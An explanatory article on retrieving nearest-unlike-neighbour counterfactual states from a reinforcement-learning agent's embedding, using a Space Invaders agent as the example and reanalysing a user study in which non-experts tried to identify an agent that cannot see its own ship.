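# Nearest-neighbour counterfactual explanations of reinforcement-learning agents

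## What are a counterfactual state and an agent's embedding?

A nearest-neighbour counterfactual explanation is a way of explaining a single decision of a trained reinforcement-learning agent. Someone picks a state in which the agent chose one action, then searches the agent's recorded experience for a very similar state in which it chose another. The differences between the two states are a clue to what the choice depended on. The search judges similarity by how the agent's neural network represents the states internally, not by how they look on a screen.

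Reinforcement learning trains an agent (a program that acts) by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, called the reward. Over many steps, the training algorithm adjusts the agent to increase the total reward. The agent's policy is the learned rule that assigns each state an action, or a probability for each possible action. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network.

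### From the screen to the action

The Atari game Space Invaders is a useful running example. The player's ship moves along the bottom of the screen, takes cover under three barriers and exchanges fire with steadily approaching aliens. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, trained an agent on this game and later showed its decisions to people with no background in machine learning. In their work, a state is a game image, and the actions include moving left or right, with or without shooting, and doing nothing.

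The agent's network receives the last four frames in greyscale, each shrunk to 80 by 80 pixels, for a total of 25,600 numbers. A person who looks at only one frame has less information than the network had, because a single frame does not show which way a bullet is flying. Four convolutional layers, which pick out local visual patterns, process these numbers, and another layer condenses the result to 256 numbers. A last layer uses those 256 numbers to compute a score for each action, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

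Olson and colleagues cut the network just before that last layer. The first part, $A$, maps the state $s$ to a vector $z$ of 256 activations. The second part, $\pi$, maps $z$ to action probabilities:

$$z = A(s), \qquad \pi(z) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wz + b)$$

The vector $z = A(s)$ is the embedding of the state $s$, and $\pi$ is the action head. The whole agent applies $A$ and then $\pi$, giving $\pi(A(s))$.

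The action head receives only $z$ from the screen, so the screen can affect the agent's choice only through those 256 numbers. The agent therefore gives every action the same probability in any two states with the same embedding, however different they look to a person. States with different embeddings may lead to different actions, depending on the weights $W$ and offsets $b$ in the action head.

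Since the head is linear up to the softmax, it is easy to write down how firmly the agent prefers its chosen action $a$ to some other action $a'$. The decision margin is the difference between their two scores:

$$m = (w_a - w_{a'}) \cdot z + (b_a - b_{a'})$$

where $w_a$ is the row of $W$ that belongs to action $a$. The margin equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. At a margin of 3 the chosen action is about twenty times as probable as the other, and at a margin of 0.1 it is only about 1.1 times as probable, which is close to a coin toss between the two. A policy like this can also draw its action at random according to the probabilities. When Olson and colleagues specify that the agent "takes" the other action in a counterfactual state, they mean that this action has the highest probability there.

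### What makes an explanation counterfactual

Counterfactual explanations entered machine learning as a way to explain automated decisions about people. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed them in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, amid a legal debate over whether European data-protection law gives people a right to an explanation of such decisions. A bank can tell a rejected loan applicant "with a higher income and everything else unchanged, we would have granted the loan" without explaining how a complex model works inside, which is hard to do and of little use to the applicant. Wachter and colleagues discussed using these statements to understand a decision, contest it, and get a different one next time.

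The method behind it is a small optimisation problem. Let $f$ be the model, $x$ the original input and $y'$ the output the applicant would have liked. The search looks for a new input $x'$ that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

$$\lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term is small when the model's output for $x'$ is near the desired output. The second term is the distance between $x'$ and the original input, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

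In *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) review the methods that followed and the criteria researchers use to judge them. The decision must change in the desired way, and the change to the input should be small, ideally affecting few features. The altered input should also be plausible, meaning it could occur in reality. Gajcin and Dusparic point out that the original formula covers only the changed decision and the distance, so it does not rule out an implausible $x'$.

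This omission is serious for images, because pixel changes too small for a person to notice can often flip a neural network's output. The changed image satisfies the formula very well but explains nothing. Olson and colleagues make the same point about game frames, noting that the agent may give the desired action a high probability in a picture that anyone would recognise as fake.

The same idea applies to agents as to loan applicants, with the state as the input and the action as the model's output. The query state is the state whose action needs explaining, and the target action is the alternative action. A counterfactual state is a state that differs as little as possible from the query state but in which the agent chooses the target action. In an example from Olson and colleagues, an agent moves left and shoots, but moves right when one alien is removed from the picture. This suggests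 that the alien influenced the original choice.

A method's validity is the share of its proposed counterfactual states in which the agent chooses the target action.

### The nearest unlike neighbour

One way to get a counterfactual state is to create a new game frame with a generative model. Another is to search states that have already occurred. This second approach is much older and belongs to case-based reasoning, a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program handles a new problem by recalling similar past ones.

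Suppose a bank keeps its old loan files. To explain a rejection, a clerk could find the most similar application that the bank also rejected. This like neighbour shows little except that the bank is consistent. The most similar application that the bank accepted is more instructive. It is the nearest unlike neighbour, meaning the closest stored case with a different outcome. The few differences between it and the application being explained should include the reason for the rejection.

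The same idea applies directly to an agent that has played for a long time and has a record of its states and actions. The retrieved counterfactual is the nearest unlike neighbour, which is the recorded state with the embedding closest to the query state's among those where the agent took a different action. If the person asking specifies a target action, only recorded states with that action qualify.

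A retrieved counterfactual state is plausible because the game itself produced the frame. This is especially useful in reinforcement learning because, as Gajcin and Dusparic note, a supervised model comes with a training set against which one can judge whether an input is realistic, while an agent has no ready equivalent. A record of play can serve that purpose, but it doesn't guarantee that the retrieved state will be close to the original. In a small archive of applications, the nearest one with a different outcome may come from somebody who has little in common with the rejected applicant, which makes the comparison useless even though both files are genuine.

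Retrieval by embedding descends from the work of Wachter and colleagues, who wanted to explain a model's decisions without looking inside the model. But it does look inside, because it measures similarity between states using the network's internal representations. This is reasonable for pixel inputs, since two frames can differ in thousands of pixels without differing in anything that matters to play. It also means that which state counts as "the most similar" depends partly on the network.

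### Three questions under one name

In reinforcement learning, "counterfactual" refers to at least three lines of research, and a paper on one can appear from its title to be about another.

Olson and colleagues keep the agent fixed and vary the state to find a similar one in which the agent would have acted differently. They do not consider whether the other action would have been any good.

Other researchers hold the starting state fixed and vary the action to learn what would have followed. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, look for a sequence of actions that stays close to the recorded one but earns more reward. Their motivating example is a controller that sets an insulin dose every few minutes for a patient with type 1 diabetes. The recorded doses over one hour earned a total reward of 12.8, and a somewhat different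 set of doses earned 13.7. A doctor could use the alternative doses as advice about dosing, but they do not show which of the patient's readings led the controller to its original doses.

It is also possible to vary the policy. Deshmukh, Srivatsan and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, start from a trained agent with policy $\pi_0$ and search for the least altered policy $\pi$ that reaches a chosen level of performance:

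$$\min_{\pi}\; \lvert J_\pi - R_{\text{target}} \rvert + k\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\Vert\, \pi)$$

Here $J_\pi$ is the average total reward under the new policy, and $R_{\text{target}}$ is the desired level, which may be higher or lower than the current one. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the action probabilities have moved from the original, and $k$ sets its weight. The result is a different agent, which is compared with the original to explain the original's behaviour.

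Knowing what another action would have led to can mislead us about why an agent didn't take it. Suppose a Space Invaders agent shoots left when moving right would have taken the ship into a bullet. The agent might still have stayed put because of an alien, and might not respond to bullets at all. To find out, one has to change the bullet and the alien while keeping the agent the same. Nearest-neighbour retrieval tries to do this with frames that already exist.

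Gajcin and Dusparic's survey classifies counterfactual explanations by what might have been different (the state's features, the agent's goal, its preference among objectives, an outside event, or the social expectations placed on it) and what might have changed as a result (a single action, a plan, or a whole policy). Atari-style counterfactual states belong to one of the fifteen resulting categories, in which different state features lead to a different action. Gajcin and Dusparic think this category suits simple tasks with one goal and predictable consequences, but doubt that it is enough for other tasks. In their example, a self-driving taxi takes a long route because it is on its way to collect a second passenger, and the first passenger needs an explanation that refers to this goal.

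The objection is fair for the taxi but weaker for the Space Invaders agent. That agent's network has no separate component for a goal or a plan, and no memory beyond its four input frames. After training, its action probabilities are a fixed function of the input, so any cause of a particular choice must be in either the weights or those frames. A counterfactual state does not explain why training produced that function rather than another.

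Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorts more than 250 papers by what they explain: a policy, a sequence of interactions, or a single action. He places counterfactual states under single actions and finds only five works on them, compared with 32 on saliency maps, which are heat maps over the image showing which pixels influenced the decision. He classifies comparisons with an alternative course of action elsewhere, some as counterfactual sequences (six works) and others as explanations by expected outcome. Three of the five works on counterfactual states use generative models, one makes predefined changes to the state, and one computes a series of actions that leads to the new state. None of the five has retrieval as its main proposal, though Olson and colleagues included it as the baseline for their own generator.

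### What an agent attends to

People usually look at counterfactual states to learn what the agent attends to. Here, an agent attends to something if changing only that thing would change the action it chooses. This meaning is unrelated to the attention weights in a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, and the Space Invaders agent has no such weights.

Dependence in this sense is relative to a situation. An agent may attend to a barrier while a bullet is overhead and ignore it for the rest of the game. Information about an object in the embedding is not enough to establish dependence, because the network might encode the position of every barrier in $z$ while the action head gives that information almost no weight in the current decision.

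It is important to find out what an agent relies on before deployment, because an agent can score well for a bad reason. Gajcin and Dusparic describe an experiment in which Greydanus and colleagues added pixels to Atari frames that revealed an expert player's most likely move. The resulting agent performed well by reading these hints, so there is no reason to expect it to perform well without them. Olson and colleagues built a subtler case by masking the region of the screen that contains the agent's own ship. The masked agent scored almost the same on average as a normal one, and people who watched both play could not reliably tell which was which.

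Counterfactual states are intended for acceptance testing, the check that a buyer or user makes before putting a system to work. The user watches a replay of the agent, stops it at a key frame and asks for a state in which the agent would have acted differently. After seeing several such states, the user should be able to judge whether the agent responds to the parts of the screen that matter.

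## How is a counterfactual retrieved from the embedding?

Olson and colleagues first record the trained agent at play, and then search the record for the nearest unlike neighbour of each query state.

### Recording and searching

The recording lasts 25 million time steps. The agent plays with some exploration, taking a random action at each step with a small probability $\varepsilon$. Olson and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.2 for the equally long recording that trained their generative model. Exploration gives the search more to choose from because the game reaches positions the agent would seldom reach by itself, but it also means that some recorded actions were not the agent's own choice.

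For every step $i$ the record holds the state $s_i$, its embedding $z_i = A(s_i)$ and the action $a_i$. To explain a decision, the agent plays a new game up to the query state $s$, where it chooses action $a$. A program computes the embedding $A(s)$ and measures its L2 distance (the ordinary straight-line distance) to the stored embeddings. It then solves

$$i^{*} = \arg\min_{i \,:\, a_i \in T} \lVert z_i - A(s) \rVert_2$$

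Here $T$ is the set of acceptable actions. If the user asks about one target action $a'$, then $T$ contains only $a'$. Otherwise it contains every action except $a$. The state $s_{i^*}$ is the retrieved counterfactual.

```
record():
    repeat 25,000,000 times:
        s = current state
        z = A(s)
        a = action taken (random with probability epsilon)
        store (s, z, a)

explain(s, T):
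    z = A(s)
    best = none, best_distance = infinity
    for each stored (s_i, z_i, a_i) with a_i in T:
        d = L2 distance between z_i and z
        if d < best_distance:
            best = s_i, best_distance = d
    return best, best_distance
```

The method needs no training beyond the agent's own. The search uses the recorded actions instead of running the action head, so it treats a state where the agent only just preferred the other action the same as one where the preference was overwhelming.

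The query needs to come from a new game because successive frames are nearly identical. If the query's own game were in the record, the nearest unlike neighbour could easily be the frame a moment later, when the agent happened to switch actions. Humphreys, Guez and colleagues (2022) dealt with a similar problem in *Large-Scale Retrieval for Reinforcement Learning*, where they gave a Go-playing agent access to about 50 million recorded positions. During training, they split the games into two halves and searched only the half that did not contain the query's game. They also searched for the nearest vectors of network activations, but they did so to improve the agent's play rather than to explain it.

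A record of this kind belongs to one agent. Retraining changes $A$, and after that someone has to recompute every embedding and every action.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and the agent has two actions, $a$ and $a'$. Let the decision margin be $2x - 1$. The agent chooses $a$ when $x$ is above 0.5 and $a'$ when $x$ is below 0.5, and $y$ has no effect. The query state lies at (1.0, 0.0), where the margin is 1, and the record holds three states.

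| Stored embedding | Margin | Type | Distance to the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.8 | like neighbour | 0.14 |
| (0.0, 0.0) | −1.0 | unlike neighbour | 1.00 |
| (0.45, 0.80) | −0.1 | unlike neighbour | 0.97 |

The search skips (0.9, 0.1), although it is by far the nearest point, because the agent chose the same action there. Of the other two, it returns (0.45, 0.80), which is nearer by 0.03.

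This result is slightly unfortunate because most of the change is in $y$, which the action head ignores. The returned state differs from the query by 0.55 in $x$ and 0.80 in $y$, while the state at (0.0, 0.0) differs only in $x$, which decides the action. L2 distance gives $x$ and $y$ equal weight.

### Choosing the query state and the target action

A game has far more frames than anyone will inspect, so somebody has to pick which ones to explain. For their user study, Olson and colleagues used a rule based on the entropy of the policy, a measure of how evenly the agent spreads its probability over the actions:

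$$H = -\sum_{a} p_a \ln p_a$$

The entropy is 0.69 when two actions have probabilities of 50% each, and 0.20 when the probabilities are 95% and 5%. The researchers also kept the query states more than ten time steps apart to avoid selecting nearly identical ones. Using a fixed rule prevented them from hand-picking examples that made their method look good.

The choice of query state affects how close a retrieved counterfactual can be. Suppose the margin between $a$ and $a'$ is $m$ at the query state. Any embedding at which the agent prefers $a'$ must then lie at a distance of at least

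$$\frac{m}{\lVert w_a - w_{a'} \rVert_2}$$

where $w_a$ and $w_{a'}$ are the two actions' rows of weights in the action head. In the two-dimensional example this is 1/2, the distance from the query to the point (0.5, 0.0), but no recorded state lies there. When the agent is nearly indifferent, the minimum is close to zero and a very similar state might exist. When it is confident, even a perfect record could not contain an unlike neighbour closer than the minimum.

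The user can specify the target action, for example by asking why the agent did not move right. Olson and colleagues did not specify one and accepted the nearest unlike neighbour, whatever its action. This gives the closest match available, since fixing the action only removes candidates. For their generative model, they instead chose the action that required the largest change. They judged that using this rule for retrieval would often have returned dramatically different frames.

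With an open target, the comparison may not answer the user's question. In one of their examples, the agent moved left and shot in the query state, and the search returned a state in which it moved left without shooting. That pair might help explain when the agent shoots, but it doesn't help a user who wants to know why the agent moved left.

### Displaying the difference

Differences between two game frames can be hard to spot, so Olson and colleagues place a third image between them that highlights the changes. They subtract one frame from the other pixel by pixel, take the absolute values, and blur the result so that a change in something as small as a bullet spreads into a visible patch. They then render the blurred image in a single colour, blue for Space Invaders, and lay it over the query frame.

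The highlights are computed without the network, so they mark every visible difference between the frames, whether or not it affected the action. They can also miss differences that did affect the action, because the agent received four frames per state and the highlights compare only the latest one from each. For example, a bullet in the same place in both frames is not highlighted, even if it was travelling in opposite directions in the two states.

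### Storage and speed

An embedding of 256 four-byte numbers takes 1,024 bytes, so 25 million of them take 25.6 GB. The actions add 25 MB at one byte each. The frames take 160 GB even in the shrunken greyscale version, at one byte per pixel, but they can stay on disk because the program opens only the frame it returns.

An exact search may have to calculate 25 million distances for one query, which means squaring 6.4 billion differences. A machine with all the embeddings in memory can do this in seconds, which is fast enough to prepare the user study's twenty query states in advance but could annoy someone stepping through a replay and asking about frame after frame.

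Approximate search makes this much faster and occasionally misses the true nearest neighbour. Douze, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *The Faiss library*, describe a popular software package for it. One of its methods sorts the stored vectors into $K$ clusters in advance. For each query, it compares the query with the $K$ cluster centres and then searches only the $P$ nearest clusters. With $N$ vectors in clusters of equal size, the number of distances to calculate is

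$$K + P\,\frac{N}{K}$$

and this is smallest when $K = \sqrt{PN}$. For 25 million embeddings and 16 clusters searched per query, the best $K$ is 20,000. The search then calculates 40,000 distances instead of 25 million, a saving of about 600 times. Douze and colleagues warn that the formula is rough, since real clusters vary in size and finer clusters require a search through more of them for the same accuracy.

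Compression also saves memory. Storing each number in one byte instead of four reduces the 25.6 GB to 6.4 GB. Another method splits each vector into pieces and replaces each piece with the number of the most similar entry in a small codebook. With 32 pieces and one byte for each, all the embeddings fit into 0.8 GB. These codes distort the distances, but a program can use them to find a shortlist and then rank it using the original vectors.

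The condition on the action complicates approximate search, because a standard index ignores actions. *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search*, a 2025 benchmark study, describes a simple remedy, which is to retrieve a batch of neighbours, discard those that fail the condition, and repeat with a larger batch if too few remain. This could be slow for a confident agent, because the nearest thousand neighbours may all have the same action as the query. An Atari game has few actions, so it is easier to build a separate index for each action. A search for a specific target action then uses only that action's index, while a search for any alternative action uses every index except the one for the agent's own action.

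If an approximate search misses the nearest counterfactual, the explanation is only slightly worse. The user still gets a real state with a different recorded action, though one a little further away.

### Variations on the search

The most obvious variation is to measure distance between the observations themselves. *Outcome-Guided Counterfactuals for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Yeh, Sequeira and colleagues, 2022) does this for a pole-balancing task, a grid game called Canniballs and a custom scenario in the strategy game StarCraft II. Its distance adds one for each categorical feature that differs between two observations and, for each numerical feature, the difference as a fraction of that feature's full range. The method looks for a change in a quantity such as the agent's confidence or expected reward, rather than a different action.

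Their retrieved states were realistic but often very far from the query. In Canniballs the average distance was about 1,755, compared with 19 for one of their generative methods, and the record held no suitable state for a third of the queries. The search already minimised this distance, so no other retrieval rule could have found a closer state in the same record. However, the records were small, with about 137,000 to 213,000 frames per environment, less than a hundredth of what Olson and colleagues collected.

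The distance between two observations may also have little to do with how important their differences are. Humphreys and colleagues expected nearest-neighbour search on raw observations to work only in the simplest domains, because one stone can transform a Go position.

One can also keep the embedding and change the distance, for example to cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two vectors. Software that searches by L2 distance still works if every vector is first scaled to length 1, because the squared L2 distance then equals $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the vectors, and gives the same ranking as cosine distance. But the action head's output can depend on length too. In the two-dimensional example, (1.0, 0.0) and (0.4, 0.0) point in the same direction, so their cosine distance is zero, yet the agent chooses $a$ at one and $a'$ at the other.

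Standardised distance divides each number in the embedding by its standard deviation over the record, so that numbers with a wide spread do not dominate. This can change which state the search returns. If $x$ varied twice as much as $y$ in the example, a difference in $y$ would count twice as much as an equal difference in $x$. The distance to (0.45, 0.80) would rise from 0.97 to 1.69 in units where $x$ keeps its scale, and the search would return (0.0, 0.0) instead. That state is more useful here, but only because of the numbers in the example, since standardising accounts for how much each number varies and not for how much the action depends on it.

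An earlier layer of the network preserves more of the screen's layout. In the agent of Olson and colleagues, the last convolutional layer outputs 32 grids of 5 by 5, or 800 numbers, and a record of these outputs would take 80 GB. The first convolutional layer outputs 51,200 numbers, which would take about 5 TB. Humphreys and colleagues reduced the size of their activations with principal component analysis, a standard way to represent vectors with fewer numbers while keeping as much of their variation as possible.

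A single retrieved state may be a fluke, so it can help to retrieve several. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance* (Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio, 2025) does this for image classifiers, using the layer just before the output. For each image, it retrieves the $k$ nearest training images from each class, including the predicted one. In one example, a network trained only on the digits 0 to 5 classified an 8 as a 3, but the neighbours showed that the image was closer to the 2s. The equivalent for an agent is a short list of states for each action. The states in a list should come from different games or well-separated moments, because otherwise they may all show the same scene.

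Continuous actions need a definition of "different". A controller like the insulin pump discussed by Dong and colleagues sets a dose, and almost every recorded dose differs at least slightly from the one in question. Yeh and colleagues used a threshold for their numerical outcomes, and the same idea works for actions. The search accepts a recorded state only if

$$d\,(a_i - a) \geq \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the smallest change that counts, and $d$ is $+1$ for a higher dose and $-1$ for a lower one. With a small $\delta$, the search finds very similar states with trivially different doses. A larger $\delta$ makes the contrast in dose more meaningful but leaves fewer states to choose from.

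RACCER, a method covered in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), instead measures closeness by the number of actions needed to get from one state to the other. It explores states reachable from the query state, so it needs access to the environment, whereas retrieval needs only the record.

### Real frames and small changes

A retrieved state is always real, which is also why *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) explains a classifier's output with the nearest training example that has a different label. But a real state may still be atypical, since some recorded states may exist only because exploration forced the agent into a position it would normally avoid.

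Retrieval also does not guarantee a small visible change. Olson and colleagues found that even 25 million steps of play did not always include a state close to the query. They doubt that anyone could record enough play to cover every state of a reasonably complex game. Twenty aliens that can each be alive or dead already allow about a million combinations, before counting the positions of the ship and bullets or the damage to the barriers.

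For tabular data, counting the features that differ is a simple test of whether a retrieved case is close enough to the query. In *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, Keane and Smyth (2020) call a nearest unlike neighbour good if it differs in no more than two features. This count does not work for pixels, because moving one alien changes dozens of them. A program could instead reject any state beyond a maximum distance from the query in the embedding. This would remove the worst matches by that measure, but some of the remaining pairs could still look very different on the screen.

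## Did retrieved counterfactuals show people what an agent attends to?

In the second of their two user studies, Olson and colleagues tested whether explanations, including retrieved counterfactuals, helped non-experts find the flawed agent out of two Space Invaders agents. Retrieved counterfactuals did badly on this task, which is a better test than asking people whether an explanation seemed helpful because it has a right answer.

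### The blind agent

The flawed agent was the masked one mentioned earlier, which cannot see its own ship. This hardly affected its average score, though a human player would find it very hard to dodge bullets without knowing where their ship was.

Sixty people took part, none of them experts in machine learning. Thirty saw retrieved counterfactuals, and the other thirty saw generated ones, which a neural network produced by redrawing the query frame. Apart from that, both groups did the same things in the same order:

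1. They watched videos of both agents playing and judged which one was flawed. They could also answer that they couldn't tell.
2. They went through 20 screenshots, each with its counterfactual explanation, and for each one answered which objects in the game the agent was attending to.
3. They judged again which agent was flawed, and in what way.

The first judgement showed how much people could tell just from watching, so the researchers could compare each participant's answers before and after the explanations.

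The explanations could reveal the flaw, but only indirectly. Moving the ship never changes the blind agent's action, because the agent cannot see it. A counterfactual state that contains only the necessary changes must therefore leave the ship exactly where it was in the query frame. One such screenshot is weak evidence, because the normal agent may also have acted in response to an alien rather than the ship's position. But after many screenshots in which aliens and bullets change and the ship never does, an attentive viewer might begin to suspect that the agent ignores the ship.

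This reasoning works only if the changes are minimal. The tutorial told participants in both groups that they would see "the smallest amount of change".

### The results

| | Retrieved (30 people) | Generated (30 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the flawed agent after the videos | 19 (63%) | 17 (57%) |
| Picked the flawed agent after the explanations | 14 (47%) | 27 (90%) |
| Named the flaw | 5 (17%) | 18 (60%) |

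The two groups started out about equal. After the explanations, the number of people with the right answer rose by ten in the generated group and fell by five in the retrieval group.

Naming the flaw is harder than picking the flawed agent. Someone guessing at random would name it correctly 12.5% of the time, so between three and four people in a group of thirty would be expected to get it right by chance. Five people in the retrieval group did, and guessing would produce five or more correct answers about a third of the time. There is therefore no good evidence that the retrieved counterfactuals helped anyone recognise that the agent couldn't see its ship, though thirty participants are too few to rule out a small benefit.

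Nine people in the retrieval group picked the wrong agent before the explanations, and nine did so afterwards. The number who couldn't tell rose from two to seven, while the number who picked the right agent fell by five. These are net changes, so some people may have switched in each direction. Among those who picked an agent, 68% were right at first and 61% at the end, which is a small change.

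The retrieved frames seem to have confused people rather than misled them. If the frames had persuaded many people that the blind agent was the healthy one, wrong picks should have increased.

### Why retrieved frames could confuse people

Some of the frames were confusing. In one retrieved example from Olson and colleagues, the ship is in a different place in the counterfactual state, although the agent can't see the ship. Its position therefore can't have made the agent choose differently. The position differs because the search doesn't require objects the agent can't see to stay in the same place.

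A participant has no way to know this. She has been told, incorrectly, that the picture shows the smallest change that leads to a different action, and she sees a highlighted patch where the ship has moved. She reasonably but wrongly concludes that the agent attends to its ship, which is what she needs to get right to find the flaw.

If the ship happens to stay put in the next example, she has one picture that suggests the agent attends to the ship and another that suggests nothing in particular. Another pair, like the one described earlier, might differ only in whether the agent shoots, which reveals little about how it steers. After twenty such examples, she could reasonably answer "can't tell".

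The generated counterfactuals had an advantage in the blind-agent task. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) point out in *GANterfactual-RL* that these counterfactuals only need to leave the object the agent cannot see unchanged. In the group shown generated counterfactuals, twenty-seven people found the blind agent and eighteen worked out what was wrong with it. This shows that people can notice that an object never moves, but not that they could say which of the aliens, bullets and barriers the agent was responding to at a given moment, or how. The blind-agent study did not test that harder task.

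### Is the fall to 47% real?

The fall from 63% to 47% amounts to five people. Olson and colleagues give a p-value of 0.14, which means that if the explanations had no effect, a change at least this large would still occur about one time in seven. The fall is therefore not significant by the conventional threshold of one in twenty.

A short calculation confirms that the fall is not significant, whatever the individual answers were. The same thirty people answered twice, so only those who switched are informative. Let $b$ be the number who went from a right answer to another answer, and $c$ the number who went the opposite way. Since the total fell from 19 to 14,

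$$b - c = 5$$

If the explanations had no effect, each switch was equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. The most lopsided possibility is that five people switched away from the right answer and nobody switched to it. The chance that five coins all land on the same side is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = 0.0625$$

Every other possibility is less lopsided and so gives a higher p-value. With six switches one way and one the other, for instance, the p-value is 0.125. This is the exact McNemar test, and here it cannot give a p-value below 0.05, so the study does not establish that retrieved counterfactuals made people worse at finding the flawed agent.

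The improvement in the generated group is significant under the same test. The number of right answers rose by ten, and only three people were wrong at the end, so at most three could have switched from right to wrong. The p-value is between 0.002 and about 0.02, depending on how many did.

These sums are worth doing because the preprint's statistics are inconsistent. In the text, Olson and colleagues also report a significant improvement for the retrieval group (p = 0.0009), but their table shows that this group gave fewer right answers than before. They give two different p-values for the generated group, one of which is 0.0011.

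The 0.0009 probably comes from a chi-square goodness-of-fit test. This test compares observed counts $O$ with expected counts $E$, and the printed value fits if the expected counts are the answers that the same people gave before the explanations. Taking the right picks, the wrong picks and the "can't tell" answers in that order,

$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O-E)^2}{E} = \frac{(14-19)^2}{19} + \frac{(9-9)^2}{9} + \frac{(7-2)^2}{2} \approx 1.3 + 0 + 12.5 = 13.8$$

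which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.001. The same procedure reproduces the 0.0011 for the generated group.

Nearly all of the 13.8 comes from the last term, so the result was "significant" because more people gave up. The answers changed but did not improve. The test is also a poor choice for these data. It treats the first round of answers as if they were known exactly, it does not account for the same people answering twice, and its approximation is unreliable when an expected count is as small as two.

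The final results of the two groups are the most useful comparison for choosing between the methods. Twenty-seven of thirty people found the flawed agent with generated counterfactuals, against fourteen of thirty with retrieved ones (chi-square 13.0, p-value about 0.0003). Eighteen people named the flaw with generated counterfactuals and five did with retrieved ones (p-value about 0.0006). Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the gap, and so is practice, because both groups had the same videos, the same number of screenshots and the same repeated question about objects.

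### What the comparison leaves open

But the difference between the groups may not be entirely due to retrieval, because the search accepted any target action, while the generative model aimed for the one that required the largest change.

The generative model's rule for choosing target actions tends to produce larger contrasts, with more visible changes in each picture. People can more easily notice that the ship never moves when many other things do. Some of the generated group's advantage could therefore come from the choice of target action. Measuring how much would require running both methods on the same target actions.

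The largest-change rule suits retrieval badly, so a fairer design might give both methods the nearest unlike neighbour's action as the target. The generative model would then lose its more dramatic contrasts, and retrieval would be no worse off.

The study also had no group that saw the twenty screenshots without counterfactuals. Finding out whether retrieved counterfactuals do harm would require such a group, to show what happens when people simply think about the two agents for longer. The group would have to be much larger than thirty people. If the true rates were 63% without counterfactuals and 47% with them, each group would need about 135 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

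A new study could also vary the instructions. Participants believed they were seeing the smallest possible change, but a search through a finite record returns only the closest recorded frame, and some of the differences in it may be accidental. People who know this might discount a ship that moves in one picture but not in the next. Or they might become more suspicious of all the pictures and learn even less. Every participant received the same instructions, so the study did not test either possibility.

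### Later studies with people

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the retrieval condition with people. A few come close.

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study to this question. It trained four agents on the Atari game Ms. Pacman, each rewarded for something different: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. A hundred people then saw explanations of the agents' decisions and tried to tell which of the four goals the agent was pursuing, a task where random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

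For a given observation, one of the four kinds of explanation was a video, retrieved from the agent's training, of what it had done after a similar observation. Participants identified the goal 53.0% of the time with these videos, compared with 34.9% with a description of the rewards the agent expected over its next 40 steps, 28.7% with a sentence describing its next action, and 22.5% with a saliency map.

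So recorded experience can teach people something about an agent. But these videos were not counterfactuals, because the search did not require the agent to take a different action. They are more similar to like neighbours than to unlike ones, except that a video also shows what happened next. Seeing an agent chase ghosts for a while is good evidence that its goal is to eat them, but much weaker evidence about which objects on the screen determined its first move. Even goals were hard to identify from the videos when strategies overlapped. People recognised the agent that ate pills and ghosts 69.3% of the time, but they recognised the agent that ate dots only 40.5% of the time and often mistook it for the one that ate pills and ghosts.

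The saliency maps did worst, although they show most directly what influenced an action. For each of the four goals, the answer people chose most often was wrong. Towers and colleagues suggest that the features people think matter for a goal differ from the ones a network uses, so people who look at a map of the network's important features infer a different goal. The same could happen with counterfactual states. People who have played Space Invaders expect a player to watch its own ship, which may make it harder for them to accept that an agent doesn't.

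Participants' ratings of how well they understood an explanation, and how easy it made the task, did not correlate with their accuracy for any of the four kinds of explanation. This is a reason to give more weight to their accuracy in the blind-agent study than to anything they said about the explanations.

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, tested generated states on 70 people. Their agent was a simulated robot that made coffee from odd ingredients such as lava. The researchers deliberately trained it so narrowly that it failed when they changed its surroundings, for instance by moving, blocking or removing an object it needed. Participants saw a video of the robot failing and four snapshots. They then had to identify the cause by picking one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it,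 so a random guess had a one in sixteen chance of being right. Next to each snapshot, 37 of the participants also saw a generated image of how the world should have looked for the robot to act correctly. They were significantly better at identifying the cause than those who didn't see these images.

This is further evidence that ordinary people can use a picture of an alternative state to work out why an agent did something. The study had no retrieval group, although the task looks well suited to one. The robot never encountered a moved or missing object in training, so any frame from its training record would have shown the kitchen unaltered. Retrieval might do much better here than it did with the blind agent, where the problem was an object that kept moving for no relevant reason.

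Huber and colleagues also ran a user study, in which their generator did best at helping people analyse the strategies of different agents. In 2026, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* compared four counterfactual methods, none of them nearest-neighbour retrieval, on a simulated bike-sharing system, using computed measures such as similarity and plausibility.

The evidence on whether retrieved counterfactuals show people what an agent attends to comes from one game and one planted flaw. The flaw was unusual because finding it meant noticing that something never changed. Other agents have the opposite problem and rely on something they should ignore, like the agent that learned to read an expert's moves from extra pixels on the screen. To find that kind of flaw, a viewer would look for something that changes in picture after picture, and occasional accidental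 differences would be less misleading. Nobody seems to have tested whether retrieved counterfactuals help people find such a flaw.

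## What makes two states close in the embedding?

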